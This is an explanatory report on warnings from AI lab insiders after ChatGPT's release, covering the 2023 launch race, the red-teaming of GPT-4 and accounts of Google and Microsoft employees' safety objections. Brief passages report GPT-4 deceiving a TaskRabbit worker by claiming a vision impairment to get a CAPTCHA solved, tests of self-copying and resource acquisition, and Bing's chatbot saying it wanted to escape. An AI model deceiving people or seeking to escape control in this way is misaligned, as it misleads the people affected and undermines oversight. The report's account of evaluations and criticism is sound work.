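# Private warnings from AI lab employees after ChatGPT's release, and their relation to whistleblowing

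## ChatGPT's release, the AI labs and the people who work in them

Since late 2022, people who work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI labs, have warned outsiders, publicly or in confidence, about dangers they believed they saw there. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Their insiders are their current and former employees, contractors and board members. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, say that people inside AI companies contacted them in early 2023, weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, to warn that a dangerous race had begun. Labs keep much of their work secret, and for months at a time their staff may be almost the only people who know what a new model can do. An insider who speaks up may therefore be passing on facts that nobody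 outside could have found out, and may also be breaking a contract.

### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The program answers typed questions and requests in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. OpenAI took a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and trained it further on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI (2022) warned in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and would sometimes comply with harmful requests. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months, according to Thompson's overview *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022, later updated).

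Google had particular reason to worry because it had not yet offered the public a chatbot to rival ChatGPT. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had presented its own conversational model, LaMDA, about two years before. In December 2022 SiliconANGLE (2022) relayed a New York Times report that Google regarded the new programs as a "code red" threat to its search engine, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended dozens of meetings in response. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes Pichai's later explanation that Google's version still had too many problems for release, and that the company would probably have launched a chatbot "a few months down the line".

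Microsoft was already an investor in OpenAI. On 23 January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a further "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment", which the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra later put at $10 billion. On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a small version of LaMDA, and gave it to a group of "trusted testers". Google said in *An important next step on our AI journey* that it would combine their feedback with its own tests before a wider release. On 7 February Microsoft (2023) launched a limited preview of a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chat function. It ran on an unnamed OpenAI model that Microsoft described as "more powerful than ChatGPT".

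The preview soon caused alarm. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a conversation in which the Bing chatbot produced statements that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Microsoft and OpenAI then "raced to reassure the public" (Fortune, 2023). On 14 March OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, which it advertised as better at reasoning than ChatGPT (Virtualization Review, *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'*, 2023). Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, though its vice presidents Hsiao and Collins still called it "an early experiment" (*Try Bard and share your feedback*, 2023).

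All this took sixteen weeks. The sequence is consistent with a race, but it's unclear from the dates alone how much the rivalry hurried anyone. Pichai has said Google would have launched a chatbot within months anyway, and outsiders tested Bard for six weeks before the public could try it. Whether a company cut something short depends on what it had planned, and that information is inside the company.

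### What people inside a lab can see

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, an account of the model's risks published at its launch, dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had therefore had a stronger model in-house for about three months, and it did not release that model under the name GPT-4 for another three and a half. Journalists and legislators spent the winter discussing a system that OpenAI's staff knew was out of date. Some members of the public were already using GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing preview without being sure of it. Many people had assumed that the preview ran on GPT-4, and on the day of the model's release, GeekWire reported, Microsoft confirmed that it had been running on an early version for five weeks.

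Insiders also see how a model behaves before the company has made it safer. From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields ranging from cybersecurity to nuclear risk, to search for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red teaming. An early version of GPT-4 answered a request for ways to kill as many people as possible with one dollar, and it completed a text that promised instructions for making a dangerous chemical at home. The public version refused both requests. The testers found that GPT-4 could in some cases save several hours of research on weapons compared with a search engine, although its answers were often vague or wrong and they could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Murgia (2023), writing in the Financial Times, credited the exercise with keeping such "alarming findings" out of the released product. OpenAI was more cautious, saying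 that it had reduced many of the risks but that many remained.

People who examine only the finished product examine the model and its safeguards together. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) pointed out that most of the researchers who posted their experiments with ChatGPT after November 2022 were using a version that already had safety features. They could show that the safeguards sometimes failed, but they could not directly examine the model without them.

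Even the testers OpenAI invited saw less than its staff. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and resources without human help. It found the model ineffective at these tasks, although in one test GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, which is meant to keep out automated programs, by writing that it was a person with a vision impairment. OpenAI did not give the center the final version of the model or let it train the model further for these tasks, and acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both.

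OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that it feared "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", and that this was one reason it had spent six months on safety work before the release. It had also asked forecasters with good track records how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the pace of the race. They predicted that delaying the release another six months would reduce the acceleration, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI still released the model in March. It had therefore studied the danger of a race, and had a prediction about how to lessen it, before anyone outside could ask about either. The decision to release doesn't prove recklessness, because the forecasters were asked about acceleration and did not weigh it against the benefits of a release.

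A skipped procedure is even harder for outsiders to detect, because a launch looks the same to users with or without a safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft apparently tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing in India without the board's clearance and, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, against OpenAI's advice. The test left some public traces, and in February 2023 Fortune reported that users in India seemed to have used the chatbot months before Roose did. Those users could not have known that a review was missing.

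In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that an OpenAI employee had taken Tasha McCauley, a board member, aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told them that it was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4 but later confirmed that they had. It is less clear who at OpenAI knew, and when, because Madhyamam also reported that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time.

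Board members may see less than engineers do. Helen Toner, who sat on the board with McCauley, said in 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated the point under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). The jury also heard McCauley speak of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Both women had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and have an interest in how that decision looks. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the India test contributed to the decision. Some claims at the trial had less support than theirs. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4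 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. But according to Piedmont Exedra, the lawyer asked an expert witness to assume this, which is not evidence that it happened.

### Why so much depends on insiders

Much of what the public knows about the making of GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's own system card. The card is frank in places, but OpenAI decided what went into it, and acknowledged that it had "cherry picked" the examples and that the card was not comprehensive. The company published it on the day of the launch, too late for anyone outside the company to argue for a delay. Few laws at the time required a lab to disclose even that much.

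By late 2026 the law requires somewhat more of AI companies. California makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the European Union requires reports of serious incidents to its regulators. But these incident reports go to officials, and the companies still decide much of what the public is told. In September 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in an interview for Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that he wanted a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," he said, adding that OpenAI was not alone. There is also still a gap between building a model and releasing it. That same month OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than the GPT-6 Astra it had just put on sale, had solved one of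 the seven Millennium Prize problems.

Insiders' reports still need checking. A claim that the labs are racing covers several companies, and an engineer at one lab may know very little about another's plans. Insiders' motives are also hard to judge. Axios observed that the people with the clearest view of AI's progress also have the strongest incentives to keep the race going. An employee who owns shares in the company and calls for a slower pace is speaking against their own financial interest, which is some reason to believe the warning. But a warning that a product is almost too powerful to control can also serve as advertising for it.

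### Harris, Raskin and the words for what insiders do

Harris was once a design ethicist at Google. He and Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which became known for criticising social media, especially through the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. They turned to AI in early 2023. On 24 March, the Center's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) introduced a recorded talk by the two men and gave its aim as closing the gap between "splashy CEO presentations" and what people inside the labs were telling the organisation.

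A private warning is a concern that an insider tells someone outside the company in confidence, without publishing it or filing it with an authority. The calls to Harris and Raskin, as the two describe them, were private warnings. Internal dissent is disagreement or a safety concern that an employee raises within the company. The employee's question to McCauley about India was internal dissent, because McCauley was on OpenAI's board.

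A leak is an unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever its purpose. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported on a memo in which Altman, as Goldman recounts, declared his own "Code Red" over competition from Google. If nobody had authorised the memo's release, that was a leak, but it exposed no wrongdoing, since the memo was about putting more resources into ChatGPT. Whistleblowing, in a broad sense, is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or serious danger to someone who may be able to act on it. Under some narrower definitions, a confidential call to a nonprofit would not count as whistleblowing.

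One act can fall under several of these words. A caller who reads out confidential test results is both giving a private warning and leaking, and may also be whistleblowing if the listener can act on the results. Open criticism is harder to classify. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. The lines Axios quotes contain no confidential facts, only his judgement about a danger that people were already debating in public. Whether such a statement is whistleblowing depends on whether an insider's judgement can count as a disclosure.

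## The accounts of private warnings in early 2023

Harris and Raskin have described their contacts with lab insiders repeatedly since March 2023, and their account has become more detailed. At first they said that people in the AI industry were worried and had asked for outside help. By the spring of 2026, Harris was saying that friends at AI labs had called him in January 2023 to warn of a huge jump in AI's abilities. He names none of them when he tells the story, so the best way to examine it is to compare what he and Raskin have said on different occasions.

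### The AI Dilemma talk

On 9 March 2023, five days before the release of GPT-4, the two men gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" to an invited audience that included people from the technology industry. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced them. Near the start, according to a transcript on The Singju Post, Harris said he felt as if it were 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bomb, had called him from inside the Manhattan Project, which Harris had never heard of. In this imagined call, Oppenheimer warns that the world is about to change and that people are deploying the new technology dangerously, then asks, "will you help from the outside?"

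Harris immediately explained that Oppenheimer was "more of a metaphor of a large number of people" in the industry who had concerns, some of whom might be in the room. Because he was describing a feeling, the passage alone doesn't make clear whether anyone had called him. Elsewhere in the talk, he said more directly that worried people in the industry had asked him and Raskin to act, and that the two were on stage because people who worked in the field felt that it was not proceeding safely.

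Harris and Raskin also described real phone calls in the talk, but on these they asked the questions. Harris said they had been on "dozens and dozens and dozens" of calls, asking the leading AI safety people they knew what would help most. The answer was to slow the public deployment of large language models while letting research continue. Harris compared the models to aircraft and medicines, which companies must test before the public uses them. He wanted AI companies to prove their products safe instead of leaving the public to prove them dangerous. Raskin passed on two more proposals they had heard. A company should know who its customers are before it gives them a new model, and it should be liable for the damage if the model leaks. A Facebook model had just leaked, days after the company shared it with researchers.

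Neither man said how many insiders had approached them, when, or from which companies. In its written introduction to the podcast version on 24 March, the Center for Humane Technology was slightly more specific, saying that the concerns came from people "inside AI labs" and that it had "translated their concerns into a cohesive story". The talk combined published research, recent news, a survey and the speakers' own views on social media, and a listener cannot tell which parts originated with an insider.

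### The later tellings

In November 2025 Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, asked Harris whether he had heard worrying private conversations in the industry. Harris said that people there spoke differently in private, but his examples were second-hand (The Singju Post, 2025). A friend who had interviewed senior people at AI companies had told him that they "feel they'll die either way" and would rather light the fire and see what happened. Harris had also heard that a co-founder of one powerful company would accept a 20% chance of everyone dying for an 80% chance of utopia. Bartlett replied that a friend had told him almost exactly the same thing about the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Both men may have been hearing about a single remark that had passed through several people, in which case Bartlett's account does not independently confirm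 Harris's.

Harris gave a much fuller account of the calls in early 2026, while promoting the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, in which he and Raskin appear. On the podcast Talk Easy, he said the calls came from people inside "some of the AI labs" and again compared them to a call from Oppenheimer. He told another podcast host, Chris Williamson, that people inside "the major AI labs" had called in January 2023. In this account, which The Singju Post (2026) published on 2 April, they said the race between the companies was out of control and huge leaps in capability were coming. Harris added that they were "basically speaking about GPT-4 before it came out" and that they asked him to use his connections in Washington to alert the government and other institutions.

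About a week later he told the podcast host Sam Harris that the callers were friends from the technology industry who had moved to AI labs. He thought they had called a month or a month and a half after ChatGPT's launch, which would be between the end of December and the middle of January. In the transcript of this interview, also from The Singju Post (2026), he says they warned of a "huge step function", a sudden jump instead of a steady climb, and said that neither the government nor other institutions were ready. They wanted help raising public awareness.

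His first reaction was to ask why they needed him, when perhaps a thousand people had already worked on AI safety and governance for a decade. He says they came to him because those people's policy papers were not leading to action. He could offer the callers an audience. Sam Harris says in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* that over 150 million people have seen *The Social Dilemma*, and Wozniak introduced the two men in 2023 as advisers to heads of state and members of Congress. People with a message for the public and for Washington would plausibly choose him over another researcher.

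He had also been sceptical of worries about AI. Around 2015 he went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and was frustrated that people there worried about a hypothetical AI while ignoring social media. His scepticism makes it less likely that he heard only what he wanted to hear in 2023, but it also means he had little experience of judging claims about an unreleased model.

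Most of the detail comes from Harris. In *The race no one can win*, a 2026 Masters of Scale podcast interview, Raskin said that the two "really got into this work in 2023" and that people they know inside the labs still talk to them. An undated Center for Humane Technology web page about the talk gives a short account in which insiders approached the organisation in the spring of 2023.

| Telling | Who made contact | When | What they wanted |
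|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI Dilemma" talk, 9 March 2023 | Many people in the industry | Not stated | Help from the outside |
| Podcast introduction, 24 March 2023 | People inside AI labs | Not stated | Not stated |
| The Center's web page, undated | AI industry insiders | Spring 2023 | Not stated |
| Talk Easy, episode summary, 2026 | People inside some AI labs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Interview with Chris Williamson, April 2026 | People inside the major AI labs | January 2023 | Use of his Washington connections |
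| Interview with Sam Harris, April 2026 | Friends who had moved to AI labs | January 2023 | Help to raise awareness |

### What changed between the tellings

In every version of the story, worried people inside the industry make the first contact. When Harris gives details, they say that the companies are moving unsafely and ask an outsider for help. The comparison to Oppenheimer has been part of the story from the beginning. None of these accounts includes the number of callers or the name of a lab.

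The month, the friendships, the link to GPT-4 and the request about Washington all appear in the 2026 interviews but not in the talk. Harris would have known whether a friend worked at a lab, so an impostor is unlikely. But if the callers were friends, who called him depended partly on whom he happened to know.

Harris has attributed the warning of a sudden jump to different people. In March 2023 he told his audience that "we believe major step functions in AI are coming", as though he and Raskin had reached this conclusion themselves. In April 2026 he used almost the same phrase but attributed it to the callers. The idea is therefore not a later invention. He may have been hiding his sources in 2023, or he may have come to remember his own opinion as theirs.

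His description of the research behind the talk has changed too. In 2023 he said that he and Raskin had questioned the top AI safety people they knew. In 2026 he said that they had interviewed "the top 100 people in AI", and seemed to place this in January 2023. If the calls came in the middle of that month, a hundred interviews would have meant about six a day to finish by the end of January, or about two a day, which is quite possible, if they continued until the talk. The change from safety specialists to the top people in AI matters more, because people who choose to work on AI safety are more likely than their colleagues to think that AI is dangerous.

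If the talk grew out of the insiders' approach, the Center's date of spring 2023 is too late, because Harris and Raskin gave the talk before spring began. The Center probably worded the date loosely. January fits the order of events better, although Harris gave that date three years later, while promoting a film. A message or diary entry from the time, even with the names removed, would be better evidence than any of the retellings.

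### What the insiders were worried about

The race between companies is the most consistent of the reported concerns. In the 2023 talk, Harris said that the companies were in an arms race to deploy AI and win the market, "not because they want to be", and that none of them could stop it alone. He gave Williamson the example of Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded lab. If it released weaker models than its rivals, or released them later, he said, it would lose users and investors and then its influence over policy, so its caution would take it out of the race without stopping the others.

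A second worry was that companies were releasing products without enough safety work. Researchers had told Harris and Raskin that nobody had the technology to find out what else a model could do. Harris also said that thirty people were building AI for every one working on its safety. The most striking example in the talk came from a test that any Snapchat user could have run, not from an insider. Raskin had posed as a 13-year-old whom an adult was grooming, and Snapchat's recently added chatbot failed to recognise the danger and gave friendly advice.

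The coming jump in capability was different because outsiders could not easily check it. They also could not know whether governments would have time to prepare. In the talk, Raskin said that institutions had not begun to think about a world in which a voice or a video no longer proves who someone is. According to the 2026 account, the callers complained that the government itself was unready.

The most extreme outcomes have the weakest link to the January calls. Harris and Raskin twice cited a survey in which half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. Harris asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half of its engineers gave such odds. The figure came from the survey, not from a caller, and Raskin said that an AI takeover was not the subject of the talk, though he thought it was a real concern.

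In *The AI Doc* Harris quotes AI researchers who do not expect their children to reach high school. Inskeep (2026) raised this line with him on American public radio in *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence*. Harris did not say who the researchers were and instead talked about a study in which AI models playing war games escalated to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The study may be a reason to worry about military uses of AI, but it doesn't show what the researchers believe or why.

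### Does the date fit GPT-4?

One of the callers' claims, that a jump in capability was coming, can be checked against the public record. By January 2023 OpenAI had had GPT-4 in-house for about five months, and Fortune (2023) described the model as "far more capable" than ChatGPT when it came out in March. A January warning from someone at OpenAI or Microsoft fits these dates well.

It is harder to reconcile with calls from several labs, since staff at Google or Anthropic may have heard only rumours about GPT-4. Some callers may have been describing other systems, which Harris later referred to collectively as GPT-4.

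The test is also easy to pass, because by January 2023 anyone who had followed the field could have predicted that a better model would arrive soon. To show inside knowledge, a warning needs a detail that was not yet public. Tristan Harris came close to giving one when he told Sam Harris what the jump had meant: "I think GPT-4 will pass the bar exam", along with the American medical school admissions test. But it is unclear whether he was quoting a caller or summarising, and OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results in March 2023, so he could have learned of them then. In the talk, he and Raskin discussed models of the GPT-3 generation and did not mention GPT-4. They may have left it out to protect a source, or because they had heard nothing specific.

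### What an anonymous, second-hand account can show

Harris has first-hand knowledge of what people told him, but only second-hand knowledge of what was happening inside the labs. Listeners can judge his honesty and memory, but they cannot question the callers. They also do not know how senior the callers were, what they had seen for themselves, or whether they reached their views separately. If the callers had discussed their worries with each other, their accounts may be closer to one source than to several.

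If the account is accurate, some people at the labs were alarmed enough to seek outside help. It does not show how common the alarm was, because employees who were content with their company's plans had no reason to call the Center for Humane Technology. The later conversations, as Harris described them in 2023, do not show this either. He reported that "everybody" he asked favoured slower deployment, but he was asking people who specialised in AI safety.

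The callers had good reasons to want anonymity. Describing an unreleased model could breach a confidentiality agreement, whether or not the law would have protected the person who did it. So few people knew about GPT-4 in January 2023 that one precise fact might have identified its source. The callers would also have been criticising their own employers in a small industry where they might need another job. Open criticism came later, in June 2024, when a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*).

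Anonymous warnings are hard to check, because the details an outsider would need are often the ones that would identify the source. The vagueness of Harris's account therefore doesn't suggest that he made it up, but it doesn't support the account either, since an invented story would probably be vague in the same places.

Similar reports from other outsiders would help corroborate Harris's account, but a close parallel from 2023 is hard to find. The nearest comes from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who in March 2023 organised an open letter asking the labs to pause the development of giant AI systems for six months. The Guardian (2023) reported in September that the letter had more than 30,000 signatories but had not secured a pause. Tegmark said this was because technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". This agrees with what Harris says the callers told him,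 but Tegmark was talking about executives, not employees asking for help, and he was campaigning for a slowdown himself.

Ted Tremper, a producer of *The AI Doc*, says in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* that he interviewed more than a hundred people on background and developed sources among current or former employees of "every single lab". His interviews show that lab staff were willing to talk in confidence to someone other than Harris. But the film began partly with Harris and Raskin, so the interviews are not an independent check on what happened in January 2023.

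### Levy's criticism and the possible replies

Steven Levy, a technology journalist at Wired, attended the talk and criticised it that month in an article titled "How to Start an AI Panic". He agreed that AI needed care but objected, according to a summary quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, that it is "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse". The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* reports that Levy also compared the talk to *The Social Dilemma*, which he likened in tone to *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s film notorious for exaggerating the dangers of cannabis.

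*Is the AI Wolf Really at the Door*, a newsletter essay, called the presentation "breathless" and too much like a "policy panic attack". It cited Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf for its lesson that people stop listening to an alarm they hear too often. This objection should worry even those who believe the callers, because an exaggerated campaign could have made sound warnings easier to dismiss.

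Harris and Raskin can answer some of this criticism from the talk itself. Raskin said at the outset that they did not deny AI's "incredible positives", and that he was using AI to study animal communication. They asked for slower public deployment, not an end to research. They also proposed a televised discussion between the heads of the labs, safety experts and civic groups, which would have given the companies a chance to respond. The Center had also said openly that it was trying to correct the picture given by the companies' publicity, so it had less need to repeat the good news.

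They also make a more ambitious argument. Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that the benefits of AI do not prevent its harms, whereas its harms could destroy the world in which the benefits matter. For example, a cancer drug cannot stop an engineered pandemic that could leave nobody to take the drug. So the dangers deserve more attention than a simple list of pros and cons would give them. How much more depends on how likely the disaster is, and the argument doesn't include an estimate of that. Without one, it would justify giving priority to almost any catastrophe that someone can imagine.

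*The AI Doc* is a better reply to the charge of one-sidedness. Its makers interviewed more than 40 people on camera, including three of the five chief executives they regarded as leading the field. The optimists include Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon, who argue that moving too slowly is the greater danger. When Tremper asked every interviewee how the team could ruin a documentary about AI, some said by making it about killer robots. Raskin believes that optimists will recognise their own views in the film, but he is not a neutral judge. The film also came out three years after the talk that Levy criticised.

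Levy had a point about the talk. Harris and Raskin said they had not come to discuss the apocalypse, but they used a survey about human extinction near the beginning and again near the end. Raskin also told the audience that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that computing power would decide later elections. None of this shows that the calls did not happen. But speakers who put their own case so vividly may also make other people's words more dramatic when they repeat them, which is a reason to be careful with the quotations Harris attributes to his callers.

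### What followed from the calls

Harris and Raskin showed their slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. On 24 March, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an opinion article in the New York Times. Around the same time, Harris and Raskin appeared on NBC's evening news. Harris told the presenter, Lester Holt, that no one was building guardrails and that companies could not police themselves, according to a transcript posted under the title *Video Link*.

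The Center says the recorded talk has reached 3.6 million views. It also says that it briefed governors and their offices, which it does not name, and that the talk encouraged safety teams inside the companies to push harder. It gives no evidence for the claim about safety teams, which only people inside the companies could confirm. In September 2023 the two men discussed a workshop they had held in Silicon Valley. Their discussion appears in the Center for Humane Technology's *Spotlight on AI* (2023), an episode about where leading AI researchers thought the technology was heading.

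The slower deployment they had asked for did not follow. Both GPT-4 and Google's Bard reached the public within two weeks of the talk.

Daniel Kwan, one of the film's producers and a co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, recalls that Harris and Raskin contacted him and his colleague Jonathan Wang not long after ChatGPT came out, to ask how much they knew about language models and what was coming. His account is the closest thing to outside support for the timing of Harris's story. It suggests that Harris and Raskin had turned to AI fairly soon after the launch, although Kwan gives no month and does not mention calls from the labs. Kwan later sent the talk to Tremper, who joined the project. The producers had hoped to finish the film in nine months but needed two and a half years. It premiered at the Sundance festival and opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Harris did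 not produce it, but he agreed when Inskeep said that he had influenced the filmmakers.

By September 2026, Harris could cite more than private calls. *Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls* (WJLA, 2026) quotes him as saying that 1,300 employees of the top AI labs had signed a letter calling for slower frontier development. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chief executives of both companies were also urging caution by then.

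## Whether other evidence supports these accounts

Newspaper reports, internal documents and sworn testimony support one part of Harris's account, that by early 2023 some people inside the AI companies were worried about how fast their employers were moving. None of this evidence mentions a call to Harris or Raskin. The reports from 2023 are mostly about Google and Microsoft, and most of what is known about OpenAI in early 2023 came out a year or more later.

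### January 2023

The earliest support dates from January 2023, the month in which Harris places the calls. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer on 27 January, drew on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. It reported that ChatGPT's popularity was creating pressure inside both companies to move faster and perhaps to sweep safety concerns aside. Some of the six asked for anonymity because they did not have permission to speak. Harris and Raskin gave their talk, "The AI Dilemma", six weeks later, so it cannot have influenced what the employees said.

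These employees' warnings were not private, since they spoke to a newspaper and presumably expected it to print their comments. But their comments show that staff at two large AI companies were already telling outsiders that they worried about a race, which makes Harris's story more plausible.

Some of their colleagues wanted AI released sooner. Meta employees had circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster, and engineers at Google were frustrated that fear of bad publicity kept their best technology off the market. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the public had found Meta's chatbot Blenderbot boring "because it was made safe". An outsider who heard only from the worried employees would have misjudged how opinion was divided.

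Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, doubted that the race had changed much. She told the newspaper that the people who warned of harm had never had any power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." She thought Google had been slow because it had no business reason to risk its reputation, and ChatGPT may have given it one.

### The objections to Bard

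In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed the company's AI products recommended blocking the release of Bard, according to an April New York Times report that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. They believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Two people familiar with the process said that Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She also said she had "actually added more risks and harms".

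Bloomberg's report of 20 April, which appears in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), gives a similar account, saying that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, because she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, which had approved a limited launch. Gennai disputes the accounts of how she treated the evaluation and whether her reviewers had a say in the launch, but both of her replies imply that the reviewers had found risks. Few other objections from this period are as well documented.

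Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers and read internal documents. One employee who tried Bard before the launch called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February someone wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

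By then, Google had lowered some of its requirements. It scores products on their readiness for release. In December 2022, Gennai told her group that a score of "80, 85 percent, or something" on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch. Child safety still needed 100%. The Times also reviewed a recording in which she described a meeting between Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, and research and safety executives. She said Walker had told them that releasing AI was "the company priority" and had asked them to fast-track projects. Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

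The Times had 15 sources at Google and Microsoft, and some of them may also have spoken to Bloomberg, so the two reports' sources cannot be assumed to be 33 separate witnesses. Bloomberg's report is also not wholly independent of Harris and Raskin, since it repeats the Center for Humane Technology's thirty-to-one figure from the talk. But the screenshots and Gennai's statements do not depend on that figure. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

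The Google staff agree with Harris's callers that competition was weakening safety checks, but their accounts do not support the callers' warning of a huge jump in ability. They complained that Bard was unreliable, and one employee called it worse than useless. Bloomberg observed that when Google's managers discussed ethics in public, they tended to talk about a hypothetical all-powerful technology rather than the harm that existing products could do.

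### The objections at Microsoft

Objections at Microsoft began before ChatGPT existed. According to Communications Today, ethicists and other employees wrote about ten months before Bard's release that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided that summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft was therefore already rushing when ChatGPT came out, which complicates the idea that ChatGPT's release started the race.

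Five current and former employees said Microsoft applied its responsible AI rules inconsistently. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The same month Microsoft laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team, which had been recording its concerns about the new Bing. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

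It's less clear how much these employees knew about GPT-4 itself. Three people involved said ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used, although Crampton said key people had access to it. Lokmat Times, relaying a newspaper report, adds that only a few teams at Microsoft could see the inner workings of OpenAI's models. If one of Harris's callers worked at Microsoft, the caller may have seen what GPT-4 could do without knowing much about how OpenAI had built or tested it.

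### Hinton's departure and Hendrycks's remark

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He had worked there since 2013, when Google bought his company. In an interview that the New York Times published on 1 May, he said he regretted his life's work because of how people might misuse AI. Fortune (2023) reports that he left to speak freely about the dangers, but also that he called Google a "proper steward" of the technology and said it had acted responsibly.

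Hinton's departure is good evidence that a very senior insider was frightened, but not that Google was reckless. His praise for the company is hard to reconcile with what its reviewers had concluded about Bard in March, though he may have known little about their work. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher who left Google that February, was much more critical. Google had refused to let him publish a paper arguing that the largest models are especially exposed to attacks and privacy breaches. He blamed "research censorship" and described the release of the industry's new products as "premature deployment".

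On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the nonprofit's director, describing the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said that even AI researchers wrongly believed only a handful of people were so worried, when "many people privately would express concerns about these things".

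Like Harris, Hendrycks was talking about private conversations, and he had his own contacts in the industry, so his remark broadly supports Harris's account. But he named nobody, gave no dates and did not say that anyone had asked him for help. He also had a campaign to promote, which gave him a reason to suggest that many more people agreed with it than had said so.

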